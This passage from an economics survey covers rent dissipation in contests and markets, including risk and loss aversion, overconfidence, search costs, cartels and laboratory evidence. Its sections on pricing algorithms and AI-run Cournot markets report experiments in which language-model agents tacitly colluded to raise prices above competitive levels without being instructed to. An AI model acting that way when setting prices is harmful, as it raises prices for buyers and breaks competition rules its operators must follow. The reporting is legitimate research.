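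If players have different returns exponents below one, nobody drops out, but the type with the lowest exponent comes to dominate as the number of players grows, provided it remains a fixed proportion of them. This happens because its spending is the most effective when everyone spends tiny amounts. With equal numbers of players whose exponents are 0.5 and 0.8, the dissipation ratio tends to 0.5. Differences between types therefore preserve no more of the rent than diminishing returns would alone, and a small entry fee can dissipate that part too.

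### Unequal costs in a Cournot market

In a Cournot market where the price is a − X, a seller with unit cost c_i produces p − c_i cases at the equilibrium price p and earns (p − c_i)². Suppose one owner in the spring-water market has a cost of $1 a case and everyone else has a cost of $2. As more sellers join, the price approaches $2, and the low-cost owner's sales approach one case, for a profit of $1. Total profit therefore approaches $1 instead of zero, which is still small compared with the $36 that a single owner with a cost of $2 could earn.

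Vijay Adithya C and Narayanan consider infinitely many sellers with unequal costs, facing a price of a − bX, where X is total output. Since buyers want only a finite amount, sellers far down the list must produce almost nothing. An equilibrium therefore requires costs to converge to a limit r, which equals the price. Seller i, with cost c_i, produces (r − c_i)/b, so the differences between r and the sellers' costs must also have a finite sum.

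For example, suppose the price is 24 − X dollars when sellers produce X cases in total, and the sellers' costs per case are $6, $9, $10.50, $11.25 and so on, each half as far from $12 as the one before. The equilibrium price is then $12, and the sellers produce 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 cases and so on, for a total of 12. The first seller supplies half the market and earns $36 of the $48 total profit. With only the first ten sellers, the price would be within a cent of $12, so the infinitely many others barely affect it.

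The condition that Vijay Adithya C and Narayanan present as necessary and sufficient for an equilibrium is not sufficient. Total output must also equal (a − r)/b, the amount buyers want at price r. If infinitely many spring owners all had a cost of $2, they would satisfy the condition but have no equilibrium. At a price of $2 nobody would produce anything, and at any higher price they would all produce the same positive amount, so total output would be infinite. Any finite number of these owners would have an equilibrium, and its price would approach $2 as their number grew.

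This correction does not change the main conclusion that having infinitely many sellers does not guarantee perfect competition. In the example, sellers far down the list are tiny and charge almost what their water costs them, while the first seller charges twice its cost. The model takes the low costs as given, so the large profits last only if rivals cannot learn to produce as cheaply.

### Caution

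Attitudes to risk affect a contest in much the same way as productivity. When very many players compete for one prize, each is almost certain to lose whatever they spend. Let W be the value a player places on winning, measured in dollars they are almost certain to lose. If returns to spending are constant, a player drops out when total spending reaches their W, and the total spending of identical players approaches W as their number grows. W equals the prize for a risk-neutral player and is lower for a cautious one.

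Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion*, study players whose caution does not depend on their wealth. If α measures how risk-averse they are, the dissipation ratio for many identical players tends to

(1 − e^(−αV))/(αV).

Suppose a very large number of contestants compete for a $100 prize, and each would accept as little as $38 for certain instead of a coin toss for $100. Then αV is about 1, and they spend about $63 in total. The total would be about $95 if each required at least $49 to give up the coin toss, and about $20 if each would accept $14.

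The $37 left over in the first case only compensates the contestants for bearing risk. If they had to buy their places in the contest, the total they would be willing to pay would tend to zero as their number grew. Risk aversion therefore saves resources without making the players much better off.

The saving also depends on everyone being cautious. Three risk-neutral players together spend $66.67. Cautious players drop out once total spending reaches $63, so only the risk-neutral players compete. If more of them join, spending rises towards $100. A single risk-neutral player among very many cautious ones wins 37 per cent of the time and makes an average profit of about $14, so in this contest willingness to take risks earns a rent, as ability does.

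Cornes and Hartley prove that the least cautious players determine the limit, provided that enough of them keep arriving. Even when all players are risk-averse, they can dissipate the whole prize if newcomers include people closer and closer to risk-neutral. But in a square-root contest, cautious players never drop out, so they keep holding spending down. Equal numbers of risk-neutral players and the cautious players above would together spend about $43 in the limit, compared with $50 if all were risk-neutral and $32 if all were cautious.

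In small contests, cautious players may spend more than risk-neutral ones, because spending makes a loss larger but also less likely. Cornes and Hartley (2008) review earlier findings of this effect in *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests*. Economists usually rule it out by assuming that players are also prudent, meaning that the third derivative of their utility function is positive. Even then, when players are unequal, the result that caution reduces spending requires that none of them has too large a chance of winning.

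A contest among identical risk-averse players may also have more than one equilibrium. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, scaled to a $100 prize, an extra dollar is worth only a tenth as much to someone who has gained $100 as to someone who has gained nothing. With ten such players, there is one equilibrium in which each spends $5.63 and another in which three spend $18.40 each and the other seven stay out. Total spending is almost the same in both.

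### Loss aversion

Loss-averse people mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it. *Loss Aversion and the Tullock Paradox* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003) models this by counting each dollar of net gain as θ dollars, where θ is less than one, while counting losses in full. Many identical players then spend θ × r × V in total. Research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggests a θ of about ½ for small and moderate sums, which would halve spending.

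The next table applies their formula to a $100 prize with constant returns (r = 1).

| Contestants | No loss aversion (θ = 1) | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 | $40 | $25 |
| 3 | $66.67 | $46.15 | $24 |
| 10 | $90 | $49.72 | $21.23 |
| Limit | $100 | $50 | $20 |

In the last column, total spending falls as players join. Loss-averse players give their spending less weight if they win, because it then only reduces a gain. With two contestants, each has an even chance of winning, but with very many, each will almost certainly lose and so gives spending nearly its full weight. Cornes and Hartley show that total spending eventually falls in this way whenever r is 1 and θ is below ½, although each player's payoff still shrinks.

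Loss aversion can explain low spending even when there are small entry fees, which cancel the effect of diminishing returns. Loss-averse people stop entering sooner, so contest spending and fees together approach θ × V instead of V, for any r.

The explanation requires a prize that only one player can win. If players shared the prize in proportion to their spending, none would lose money in equilibrium, and loss aversion would have no effect. Cornes and Hartley suggest using this difference to test for loss aversion. With small stakes, ordinary risk aversion would lead to nearly the same spending under both rules, whereas loss aversion would lower spending when one player takes everything. They also suggest that firms may behave as if they were loss-averse because managers find it hard to justify money spent on a failed bid.

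### When small winnings seem more valuable

The explanations so far account for low spending but not for spending above the value of the prize. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, offer one explanation for both. They assume that players value their winnings separately from the cost of their effort, and that each extra dollar of winnings matters less than the one before. If v(Z) is the value of a prize of Z dollars, and effort has a constant unit cost, the dissipation ratio in a contest with one winner is

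((n − 1)/n) × v(Z)/Z.

Suppose contestants think a $25 prize is worth $50 of effort, a $100 prize $100 and a $400 prize $200. Ten contestants would spend a total of $45 competing for the $25 prize, $90 for the $100 prize and $180 for the $400 prize. The dissipation ratio would be 180 per cent for the smallest prize but only 45 per cent for the largest. This could explain why lobbying looks so small compared with the favours at stake, even though people overspend on small prizes.

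If the players share the prize, the ratio depends on how much they value the last dollar they receive:

((n − 1)/n) × v′(Z/n).

Each player's share shrinks as others join, so this value rises. With the same preferences, ten players would spend $142 on a shared prize of $100, and a thousand would spend about $1,580. Each of the thousand would receive 10 cents, value it at $3.16 and spend $1.58 to get it. Few people value a dime that highly, so the formula is hard to believe for very large groups. If the first dollar of winnings were worth no more than a dollar of effort, over-dissipation would not occur in a shared contest of any size.

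The players in these examples do not believe they are losing, since they spend less than they think the winnings are worth. Dickson and colleagues acknowledge that the usual dissipation ratio, which compares costs with the prize's monetary value, is a poor measure when players value the prize differently. Their assumption seems most plausible when people spend time or effort to win prestige. It is less convincing for a firm that spends money to make money, because the firm can subtract what it spends from what it wins.

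### Overconfidence

Overconfident players can spend more than a prize is worth even by their own valuation. In Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, each player believes that their own spending is λ times as effective as it really is, with λ above one, but judges their rivals correctly. In the simplest contest, n equally overconfident players each spend

λ × (n − 1) × V/(λ + n − 1)².

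More overconfidence raises spending if λ is less than n − 1 and lowers it if λ is greater. With few rivals, overconfident players think they are already likely to win, so they see less need to spend. With many rivals, they still think they will probably lose, but they overestimate how much another dollar would help. The table shows total spending on a $100 prize.

| Contestants | Accurate beliefs (λ = 1) | λ = 1.5 | λ = 3 |
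|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 | $48 | $37.50 |
| 5 | $80 | $99.17 | $122.45 |
| 10 | $90 | $122.45 | $187.50 |
| 100 | $99 | $147.03 | $285.47 |
| Limit | $100 | $150 | $300 |

Over-dissipation requires at least five players. With five, it begins when λ is about 1.53, where each player believes they have a 28 per cent chance of winning instead of the true 20 per cent. In larger contests a smaller λ is enough, and as the number of players grows without limit, total spending approaches λ × V. If ten players with a λ of 1.5 compete for $100, each spends $12.25 for a one-in-ten chance of winning. Each expects to make about $2 but loses $2.25 on average.

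The effect in small contests depends on how one defines overconfidence. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris contrast their result with an earlier model in which an overconfident player underestimates the cost of effort and therefore tries harder even against a single rival. They argue that people usually know the cost of effort but misjudge their chances of winning. The distinction matters much less when there are many players, because both mistakes then lead to more effort.

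Overconfidence also attracts more entrants when players choose between the contest and some other opportunity. Players with accurate beliefs do not correct the excess, because an equally able player who judges the odds correctly stays out once overconfident players spend more in total than the prize is worth. The model has no repeated play, so it does not describe how long players would keep overspending after repeated losses.

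## When do many sellers still charge more than cost?

In a Cournot market, sellers choose how much to sell, and the price falls gradually towards cost as their number grows. If they choose prices instead, two sellers can be enough to eliminate all profit. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand made this point in 1883, in a review of Cournot's book. If the two spring owners both charge $6 a case, either can win every buyer by charging $5.99. The same incentive exists at any price above the cost of $2, so $2 is the only equilibrium price, and adding more sellers doesn't change it.

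In what economists call Bertrand competition, sellers undercut each other until price falls to cost. This requires buyers who regard the products as identical and see every price, and sellers who could each supply the whole market and don't worry about starting a price war. When one of these conditions fails, even many sellers may charge more than cost. In some other markets, the cost of competing grows so fast with market size that there are never many sellers.

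### Buyers with different tastes

Suppose 1,000 people each buy one lunch, and n restaurants have the same cost c per meal but different menus. In the logit model, a standard formula for such choices, restaurant i attracts a share of buyers equal to

e^(−p_i/μ) / (e^(−p_1/μ) + … + e^(−p_n/μ)),

where p_i is its price and μ measures how strongly people's tastes differ. If μ is close to zero, almost everyone goes to the cheapest restaurant, as in Bertrand's example.

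Let s be a restaurant's share of buyers. If it raises its price p slightly, it earns more from that share but loses customers at a rate of s(1 − s)/μ per dollar, and each lost customer was worth p − c. The gain and loss cancel out when

p − c = μ/(1 − s).

Each of n identical restaurants has a share of 1/n, so the markup is μ × n/(n − 1), which approaches μ as n grows. If μ is $2, two restaurants charge $4 above cost and make a total profit of $4,000. With ten restaurants, the markup is $2.22 and total profit is $2,222. With a hundred, the markup is still $2.02, but each restaurant earns only about $20. As more restaurants are added, total profit approaches $2,000 even though the profit of each restaurant approaches zero.

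This limit depends on the distribution of tastes that the logit model assumes. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, derived the limit for many other distributions. In their model, a buyer's taste for each product is a random amount of money with density f and cumulative distribution F, and the buyer chooses the product for which taste minus price is highest. The markup is

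1 / (n(n − 1) × ∫ f(x)² F(x)^(n−2) dx).

With many sellers, the markup over cost is roughly proportional to the average gap between how much a buyer values their favourite product and their second favourite. That gap is how much more than its rivals a seller could charge the buyers who like its product best before they switched. If the values buyers place on products are spread evenly between $0 and $10, the gap averages $1 with nine products and 10 cents with 99. If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1, the gap averages $1 however many products there are. If a few values are extremely high, the gap widens as products are added, because a buyer is more likely to find one they value far more than the rest.

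The next table shows markups for four distributions of tastes, relative to the markup with ten sellers. In the Pareto column, the probability that a taste exceeds x is 1/x², which makes very strong tastes fairly common.

| Sellers | Uniform | Normal | Logit | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 305 |

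Since everyone buys exactly one unit, total profit changes in the same proportion as the markup. It falls as quickly as under Cournot competition only when tastes are uniformly distributed. With normally distributed tastes, total profit tends to zero so slowly that a million sellers would together earn about a third of what ten would. Each seller's profit tends to zero in all four columns.

The Pareto column is hard to take literally for large numbers of sellers, because it requires some people to be willing to pay enormous sums for their favourite product. The normal distribution is more natural if a person's taste is the sum of many small influences. Gabaix and colleagues point out that these tastes may be mistakes about identical products. They mention mutual funds, whose fees exceed 1 per cent of assets in most asset classes, even where hundreds of funds compete. If investors choose between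 funds partly out of confusion, the funds can keep a markup without offering any useful variety.

In these models each person buys from one seller. Parenti, Sidorov and colleagues (2016), in *Cournot, Bertrand or Chamberlin*, study buyers who consume some of every product. A buyer who consumes x units of a product gets utility u(x) from it, and total utility is the sum over all products. The relative love of variety,

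L(x) = −x × u″(x)/u′(x),

measures how quickly a product loses its appeal as someone consumes more of it. If L is zero, buyers treat the products as perfect substitutes. As a proportion of the price, the markup is

1/n + (1 − 1/n) × L(x)

when sellers choose outputs, and

n × L(x)/(n − 1 + L(x))

when they choose prices. As products are added, each buyer consumes less of each one, so both markups tend to L(0). If L(0) is zero, the result is perfect competition. If it is positive, the result is monopolistic competition, in which every seller is too small to affect its rivals but still has a markup on its own product. The economist Edward Chamberlin described such markets in 1933, and critics replied that the markup would have to disappear with enough sellers. Both sides could be right, for different buyers.

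For example, if u(x) = √x, then L is always ½. With two sellers, the markup is 75 per cent of the price under Cournot competition and 67 per cent under Bertrand competition. With ten sellers, the markups are 55 and 53 per cent, and both approach 50 per cent as the number of sellers grows.

The Cournot version of this example is equivalent to the square-root contest with the buyers' budget as the prize, so the sellers always keep at least half the budget. As in the contest, a small change to the function can change the limit. If u(x) is √(x + a) − √a, with any positive a, the markup falls to zero as the number of sellers grows.

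### Buyers who do not see every price

The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that even identical products can sell at the monopoly price if comparing sellers takes buyers any time or money, however little.

Suppose 1,000 people each want one bottle of water and would pay up to $10 for it. There are 100 sellers, and each bottle costs them $2 to supply. Each buyer starts at a random seller and must spend 5 cents to visit another. If every seller charged $2, one of them could raise its price to $2.04 without losing customers, because they would have to spend 5 cents to save 4. Once all the sellers charged $2.04, one could raise its price to $2.08, and so on until the price reached $10. A seller who then cut its price would attract no extra visitors, because buyers would not know about the cut until they arrived.

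Total profit is therefore $8,000 whenever there are two or more sellers. With a hundred sellers, each earns $80, and with a thousand, each earns $8. If comparing prices were free, the price would be $2 and no seller would make a profit. Economists call this result the Diamond paradox because a search cost of 5 cents, or even a tenth of a cent, has the same effect as a large one.

The paradox depends on every buyer having a search cost. If 400 of the 1,000 buyers saw all the prices for free, a seller who charged $9.99 while the rest charged $10 would win all 400, so the monopoly price would no longer be an equilibrium. But competition for these buyers need not eliminate profit. If the other 600 never compared prices, each of the hundred sellers could charge $10, sell to the six who happened to arrive, and earn $48. Total profit therefore could not fall below $4,800, whether there were a hundred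 sellers or a thousand. That minimum would be lower if the 600 were willing to leave a seller who charged much more than the others.

### The temptation to undercut

Sellers who meet repeatedly can also keep prices high because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Suppose n sellers of an identical product charge the monopoly price and share the monopoly profit Π equally. If anyone undercuts, they all charge cost from then on and earn nothing. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar received next period. A seller who cooperates receives Π/n in every period, worth Π/(n(1 − δ)) in total, while one who undercuts takes the whole of Π once. Collusion is therefore possible if

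Π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

More sellers make collusion harder because each seller's share of the monopoly profit shrinks while the gain from undercutting stays the same. The discount factor required to sustain collusion is 0.5 with two sellers, 0.9 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred.

This condition alone would allow very large cartels. If sellers could see and respond to each other's prices every day, and the interest rate were 5 per cent a year, the daily discount factor would be about 0.9999, high enough to sustain a cartel of more than 7,000 sellers. Large groups must face other obstacles, such as agreeing on a price without discussing it and noticing when someone departs from it.

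When products differ, sellers gain less from undercutting, since a lower price no longer attracts every buyer. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a logit market with four sellers in which each earns 0.08 at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. A seller who undercut the monopoly price could earn at most about 0.36 before the others responded. If they then returned permanently to the competitive price, a discount factor of about 0.56 would be enough to sustain collusion, compared with 0.75 for four sellers of an identical product.

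Laboratory experiments with Cournot markets support the idea that the number of firms matters mainly through this temptation. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that average output and profit did not change when the experimenters changed the number of firms but kept the incentives to collude the same.

### Collusion between pricing algorithms

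The repeated-game condition identifies only the prices sellers could sustain. To study which prices they will reach, researchers have let pricing algorithms compete with one another.

Many simple algorithms end up close to the Bertrand result. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* tests several that observe only their own profits, and most converge to the competitive price. The exception is UCB, which favours prices that have done well or that it has rarely tried. When every seller uses UCB, prices stay high, but the effect is much smaller with more than three sellers. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran markets in which two algorithms sold an identical product. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB had reached the competitive range. Reaching it took a median of about 600,000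 rounds when neither algorithm used information about the rival's price.

Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error how to respond to past prices, are more prone to collusion. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) compared them with people in markets for an identical product. The discount factor was 0.95, high enough in theory for up to 20 sellers to collude. In markets of two, the algorithms always colluded more than people did. In markets of three, replacing one person with an algorithm increased competition, but replacing most of them could raise prices, especially if the people had little experience.

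Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two agents to maximize long-run profit but did not mention collusion, and prices soon rose above the competitive level. When the researchers inserted a warning about price wars into an agent's written reasoning, the agent set higher prices, which suggests that reasoning about price wars helps keep prices up.

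Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the number of agents, using copies of a DeepSeek model and ten runs for each market size. Their percentages appear to compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, about $1.47, even though the competitive price falls as sellers join. The last column of the table compares each market with its own competitive price, assuming the same demand and costs as in Lee's market, as the reported prices suggest.

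| Sellers | Average rounds until prices settled | Reported price above competitive level | Price above competitive level for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | Not within 1,000 | 3% | 16% |

Extra sellers clearly made it harder for the agents to settle on a price, but they affected the price itself less than the reported figures suggest. By the revised measure, four agents kept the price about as far above the competitive level as two did, and five still charged noticeably more than competitive sellers would.

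The choice of model can matter more than the number of sellers. Lee ran markets of four agents for 200 rounds, using inexpensive models from four companies. Four copies of Claude gained 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72 per cent for four copies of Gemini and 24 per cent for four copies of DeepSeek. Four copies of GPT earned less than competitive sellers would, because their prices usually drifted above the monopoly price. Markets with one agent from each company gained 2 per cent on average, while a market of two Claude and two Gemini agents gained 92 per cent.

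The threat of a price war does not fully explain these high prices. After the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini lowered their prices only about a fifth of the time in the round after a rival newly undercut them. In markets with different models, DeepSeek earned more than its competitors. A firm that noticed this might switch to a more aggressive agent, so high prices among identical agents may not last once firms can choose which agent to use.

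The instructions and data that language-model agents receive also affect the prices they set. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices well above cost, even for an identical product, when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that received only summaries and updated their strategy every 25 or 50 rounds competed and drove prices down. In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, two GPT-5-mini agents charged $2.31 for a product that cost $1, but only $1.04 when the researchers told them to avoid collusion.

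Collusion can raise prices even when only the larger sellers take part. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), language models ran firms of different sizes. The larger firms restricted output, while small ones often produced at least as much as in the Cournot equilibrium. A large firm gains more from a higher price because it sells more units, so restricting output may be worthwhile even if small rivals take advantage. Prices returned to the competitive level when the researchers made only the few largest firms choose their best reply to the others. In such a market, adding many small sellers might lower prices less than changing how two or three large ones behave.

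### When the cost of competing grows with the market

If the cost of entry stays the same as a market grows, more sellers enter and the markup shrinks. Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed in the 1980s that this need not happen if firms compete by spending on quality. In a larger market, a better product brings in more revenue, so firms spend more on research or advertising, and the higher cost keeps other firms out.

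Suppose buyers spend a fixed sum S on a product and choose whichever version offers the most quality per dollar. Firms first pay for quality and then compete in a Cournot market. When their products are equally good, this market is the simplest contest with S as the prize, so each of n firms earns S/n² before subtracting what it spent on quality. If one firm's product is 1 per cent better than the rest, its earnings rise by about

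2(n − 1)²/n per cent.

A 1 per cent improvement in quality raises a firm's earnings by 4.5 per cent with four firms and 6.4 per cent with five. Suppose the same improvement always raises the firm's spending by 4.5 per cent. If there were five firms and each spent everything it earned, any of them could profit by spending more, since its earnings would rise by 6.4 per cent and its costs by only 4.5. They would all increase their spending until they made losses and one of them left. With four firms, earnings and costs would rise equally, so none would gain by spending more. This comparison does not depend on the size of the market, S, so the number of firms is the same in a market of any size.

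| Buyers' total spending | Firms if entry costs a fixed $10 million | Firms if they compete on quality | Spending on quality per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160 million | 4 | 4 | $10 million |
| $1.6 billion | 12 | 4 | $100 million |
| $16 billion | 40 | 4 | $1 billion |

With four firms, the price stays a third above marginal cost however large the market becomes, yet the firms make no net profit because they spend the whole markup on quality. Buyers benefit if the spending improves the products, but perhaps very little if it pays for advertising that cancels out a rival's.

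In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton compared food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could support many small firms in industries with little advertising, but in industries with heavy advertising, a few firms held a large share of even the biggest markets.

The limit on the number of firms holds only if quality depends mainly on spending that does not rise with output. If improving quality mainly raises the cost of each unit, as with furniture made from more expensive wood, a firm cannot drive out cheaper rivals just by spending more in advance. The limit can also disappear if buyers disagree about which product is best, because a new firm can then serve buyers who are poorly suited by existing products.

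## Do experiments and real markets show profit vanishing?

Researchers studying real contests can usually see who won but not what the losers spent. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the prize and the number of players and records every payment, so most direct evidence on rent dissipation comes from experiments with small stakes. Field studies need unusual markets in which the prize or the number of sellers is public.

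### Contests between two players

Edward Millner and Michael Pratt ran the first laboratory test of a Tullock contest in 1989. Pairs of participants competed for $8, and the pairs changed every round (design described in Sheremeta 2013, *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*). The returns exponent r was 1, so in equilibrium each participant would have spent $2, for a combined total of half the prize. They spent $2.24 each on average, for a combined total of 56 per cent of the prize.

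In a second version, r was 3 and participants spent $3.34 each, so each pair spent 84 per cent of the prize. Millner and Pratt expected 150 per cent, which they calculated by putting an r of 3 into the formula r × V × (n − 1)/n. That formula does not give an equilibrium for two players when r is above 2, so the gap between the two percentages does not show that participants held back.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed this and calculated a correct benchmark. Two players who follow the same strategy spend the whole prize on average if they can bid any amount, as in Ewerhart's example. Millner and Pratt's participants had to bid in steps, which can leave players a small profit, but the calculations by Baye and colleagues still imply that players spend more than 90 per cent of the prize in equilibrium. The participants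 spent slightly less than that, together keeping $1.32 of each $8 prize, compared with $3.52 when r was 1.

### Contests with up to nine players

*Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2013) varied only the number of players. Participants in groups of two, four or nine each received $12 per round and could spend any part of it competing for a $10 prize. A player's chance of winning equalled their share of the group's spending. They played ten rounds against changing opponents, and the experimenters paid them for one round chosen at random.

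| Players | Equilibrium spending each | Actual spending each | Equilibrium share of prize spent | Actual share spent | Equilibrium profit each | Actual profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.50 | $3.31 | 50% | 66% | $2.50 | $1.69 |
| 4 | $1.88 | $3.00 | 75% | 120% | $0.63 | −$0.50 |
| 9 | $0.99 | $3.26 | 89% | 293% | $0.12 | −$2.15 |

Participants spent about the same amount whether the game had two players or nine. As a result, total profit fell from $3.38 with two players to a loss of more than $19 with nine, although any player could have avoided a loss by spending nothing.

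Individual spending varied widely. More people spent little or nothing in groups of nine than in pairs, but others spent a great deal. Given what the others were doing, the most profitable choice in a group of nine was to stay out. Few participants learned this, and average spending in those groups fell only from about $3.45 to $3.07 over the ten rounds. When participants in pairs changed their spending, they moved towards their best reply 65 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent in groups of nine, which is no better than chance.

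Lim and colleagues explain the results by bounded rationality. In their simplest model, a player who expects a profit of u(x) from spending x chooses that amount with a probability proportional to

e^(λ × u(x)).

If λ is zero, the player picks an amount at random, and if λ is very large, the player almost always picks the best one. The estimates of λ were 0.64 for pairs and 0.32 for groups of nine. Players in pairs were therefore 1.9 times as likely to choose an amount worth $1 more on average than another, but players in groups of nine were only 1.4 times as likely. A second model, which fitted slightly better, also lets each player wrongly assume that everyone else has thought less carefully.

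Random mistakes raise average spending because the equilibrium amount is near the bottom of the allowed range. A player who chose an amount from $0 to $12 at random would spend $6 on average. As players join, the equilibrium amount falls towards zero, which leaves more room for mistakes above it than below it.

If this explanation is right, giving people less money to spend should reduce overspending. Sheremeta tested this in 2011 with four players and a prize of 120 tokens, where equilibrium spending was 22.5 each. Players with 60 tokens spent 29.3 on average, while players with 40 tokens spent 21.0. The smaller budget was still well above the equilibrium amount, so it should not have affected players who calculated correctly. Sheremeta cautions that people with more money may also feel freer to spend it.

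Some people apparently overspend because they enjoy winning, so mistakes are probably not the only cause. In another of Sheremeta's experiments, more than 40 per cent of participants spent money to win a prize worth nothing, and these participants also tended to spend more when the prize was real.

Other experiments have found that individuals do spend less in larger groups. Lim and colleagues cite *Endogenous entry in contests* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2012) as one example. Its participants faced different numbers of rivals during the session, which may have drawn their attention to group size. People who had only faced eight rivals had no such comparison.

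### How common overspending is

Sheremeta's survey covers 30 experiments with equal players and an r of 1. Participants spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount in 28 of them, and the median excess was 72 per cent. In the other two, the experimenters had capped spending well below the value of the prize.

Whether an excess of this size exhausts the prize depends on the number of players. With n players, total spending exceeds the prize only if it is more than 1/(n − 1) above equilibrium, a threshold of 100 per cent for two players, 33 per cent for four and 12.5 per cent for nine. If spending were 72 per cent above equilibrium, two players would together keep 14 per cent of the prize, but four would together lose an amount equal to 29 per cent of it.

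The excess also grows with the number of players. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalysed 39 results from the same 30 studies and found that each additional player raises the excess by about 20 percentage points. It was about 45 points higher in experiments that people played only once, which suggests that experience reduces overbidding somewhat. Chowdhury and Marini acknowledge that their data do not allow a proper meta-analysis, because they could not give more weight to the more precise studies. Nearly all the experiments were run in the United States or Britain, and all seven one-off results came from the United States.

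Overspending is common in all-pay auctions with more than two bidders but not necessarily in those with two, according to *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024). It is also less common in tournaments where performance is effort plus luck, as in the contest for research grants described earlier.

These results make the low spending on lobbying harder to explain. Caution and loss aversion could explain it in theory, but the typical laboratory participant spends too much. Participants may overspend partly because they are gambling with money the experimenter has just given them. A lobbying firm that lost money as quickly as a laboratory group of nine would soon close or cut its budget.

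### Cournot markets with two to six sellers

In experiments, sellers come closer to the theory than contestants do. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviews earlier Cournot experiments and reports new ones with two to five sellers. Two sellers sometimes colluded, and three tended to produce the equilibrium amount. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced the equilibrium amount or more. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combines earlier results with two new experiments and finds that collusion falls from two sellers to three, and again from three to four.

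Even a small excess of output can noticeably reduce profit. In the four-seller markets that Huck and colleagues used to test the stability of Cournot's process, the margin was 99 − X, where X is total output. Output averaged about 84 units instead of the predicted 79.2. At 84 units, the sellers would together earn 1,260 instead of 1,568. That is about half of the 2,450 a monopolist would earn, compared with the predicted 64 per cent.

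One possible reason is imitation. All sellers receive the same price, so if their costs are equal and the price is above cost, whoever sells the most earns the most. If the others copy that seller, total output rises. If sellers did nothing but imitate, this would continue until price equaled cost, and total profit would vanish even with only a few sellers.

Collusion could take longer to develop than the 20 to 40 rounds of a typical experiment. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let markets run for 1,200 rounds. Pairs of sellers slowly became more collusive, as in an earlier experiment of the same length. But no market with four sellers became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the Cournot equilibrium.

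The number of sellers could matter because large groups find it harder to coordinate, or because each seller in a large group ignores more of the loss it causes its rivals. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, by Nobuyuki Hanaki and Aidas Masiliūnas, separated these explanations. In ordinary markets, they too found more collusion with two sellers than with four. They then changed the payoffs so that each rival's output affected a seller three times as much in a two-seller market as in a four-seller market, which made each seller's equilibrium output and profit the same in both. The number of sellers then made no difference to collusion on average, which supports the theory that extra sellers reduce profit by changing incentives.

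These experiments can show total profit falling but not vanishing, because their largest markets had only six sellers. In a Cournot equilibrium with linear demand and constant unit cost, six sellers together would still earn 49 per cent of the monopoly profit.

### Cournot markets run by AI

In the experiment by Deshpande and Jacobson, GPT-4 agents chose how much each firm produced and how much it invested in lowering its costs. Each agent saw its own past decisions, costs and profits, along with the price and total output, but not the equations behind them. The price was 100 divided by total output, so buyers always spent 100 in total. Apart from the investment decision, this game is the same as the simplest contest, where buyers' spending is the prize and production costs are the players' outlay.

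The agents could find the equilibrium when their opponent did not cooperate. GPT-4 reached it in all three runs against a program that always chose the equilibrium output, and did the same against a program that always chose its best reply to the previous round. But when two GPT-4 agents played each other, they restricted output. In nine runs, the average price over the last 50 of 300 rounds ranged from 10 per cent to more than 80 per cent above the equilibrium price.

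Deshpande and Jacobson also ran three markets with five firms, whose equilibrium market shares ranged from 5 to 35 per cent. Prices were 12 to 32 per cent above equilibrium. The smallest firm, which did not restrict its output, more than doubled its profit.

Because total spending is fixed at 100, total profit can be estimated from prices. In equilibrium, total profit before investment costs is 50 with two equal firms and 25 with the five unequal firms. If all firms cut output in the same proportion, the reported prices imply total profits of about 55 to 72 with two firms and 33 to 43 with five. By these estimates, total profit was lower in the larger market, though still above equilibrium.

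This comparison is an imperfect test of how the number of sellers matters, because the five firms also differed in size and there were only three runs. The demand curve also makes collusion unusually attractive. Since buyers spend the same amount at any price, the firms would together earn the most by producing almost nothing. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer agents may behave differently.

### Entry in the laboratory

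Free entry should eliminate any advantage of entering over staying out. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* describes an experiment in which players know a market's capacity and privately decide whether to enter. Each additional entrant lowers every entrant's payoff by the same amount, and once the market is full, entering earns no more than staying out.

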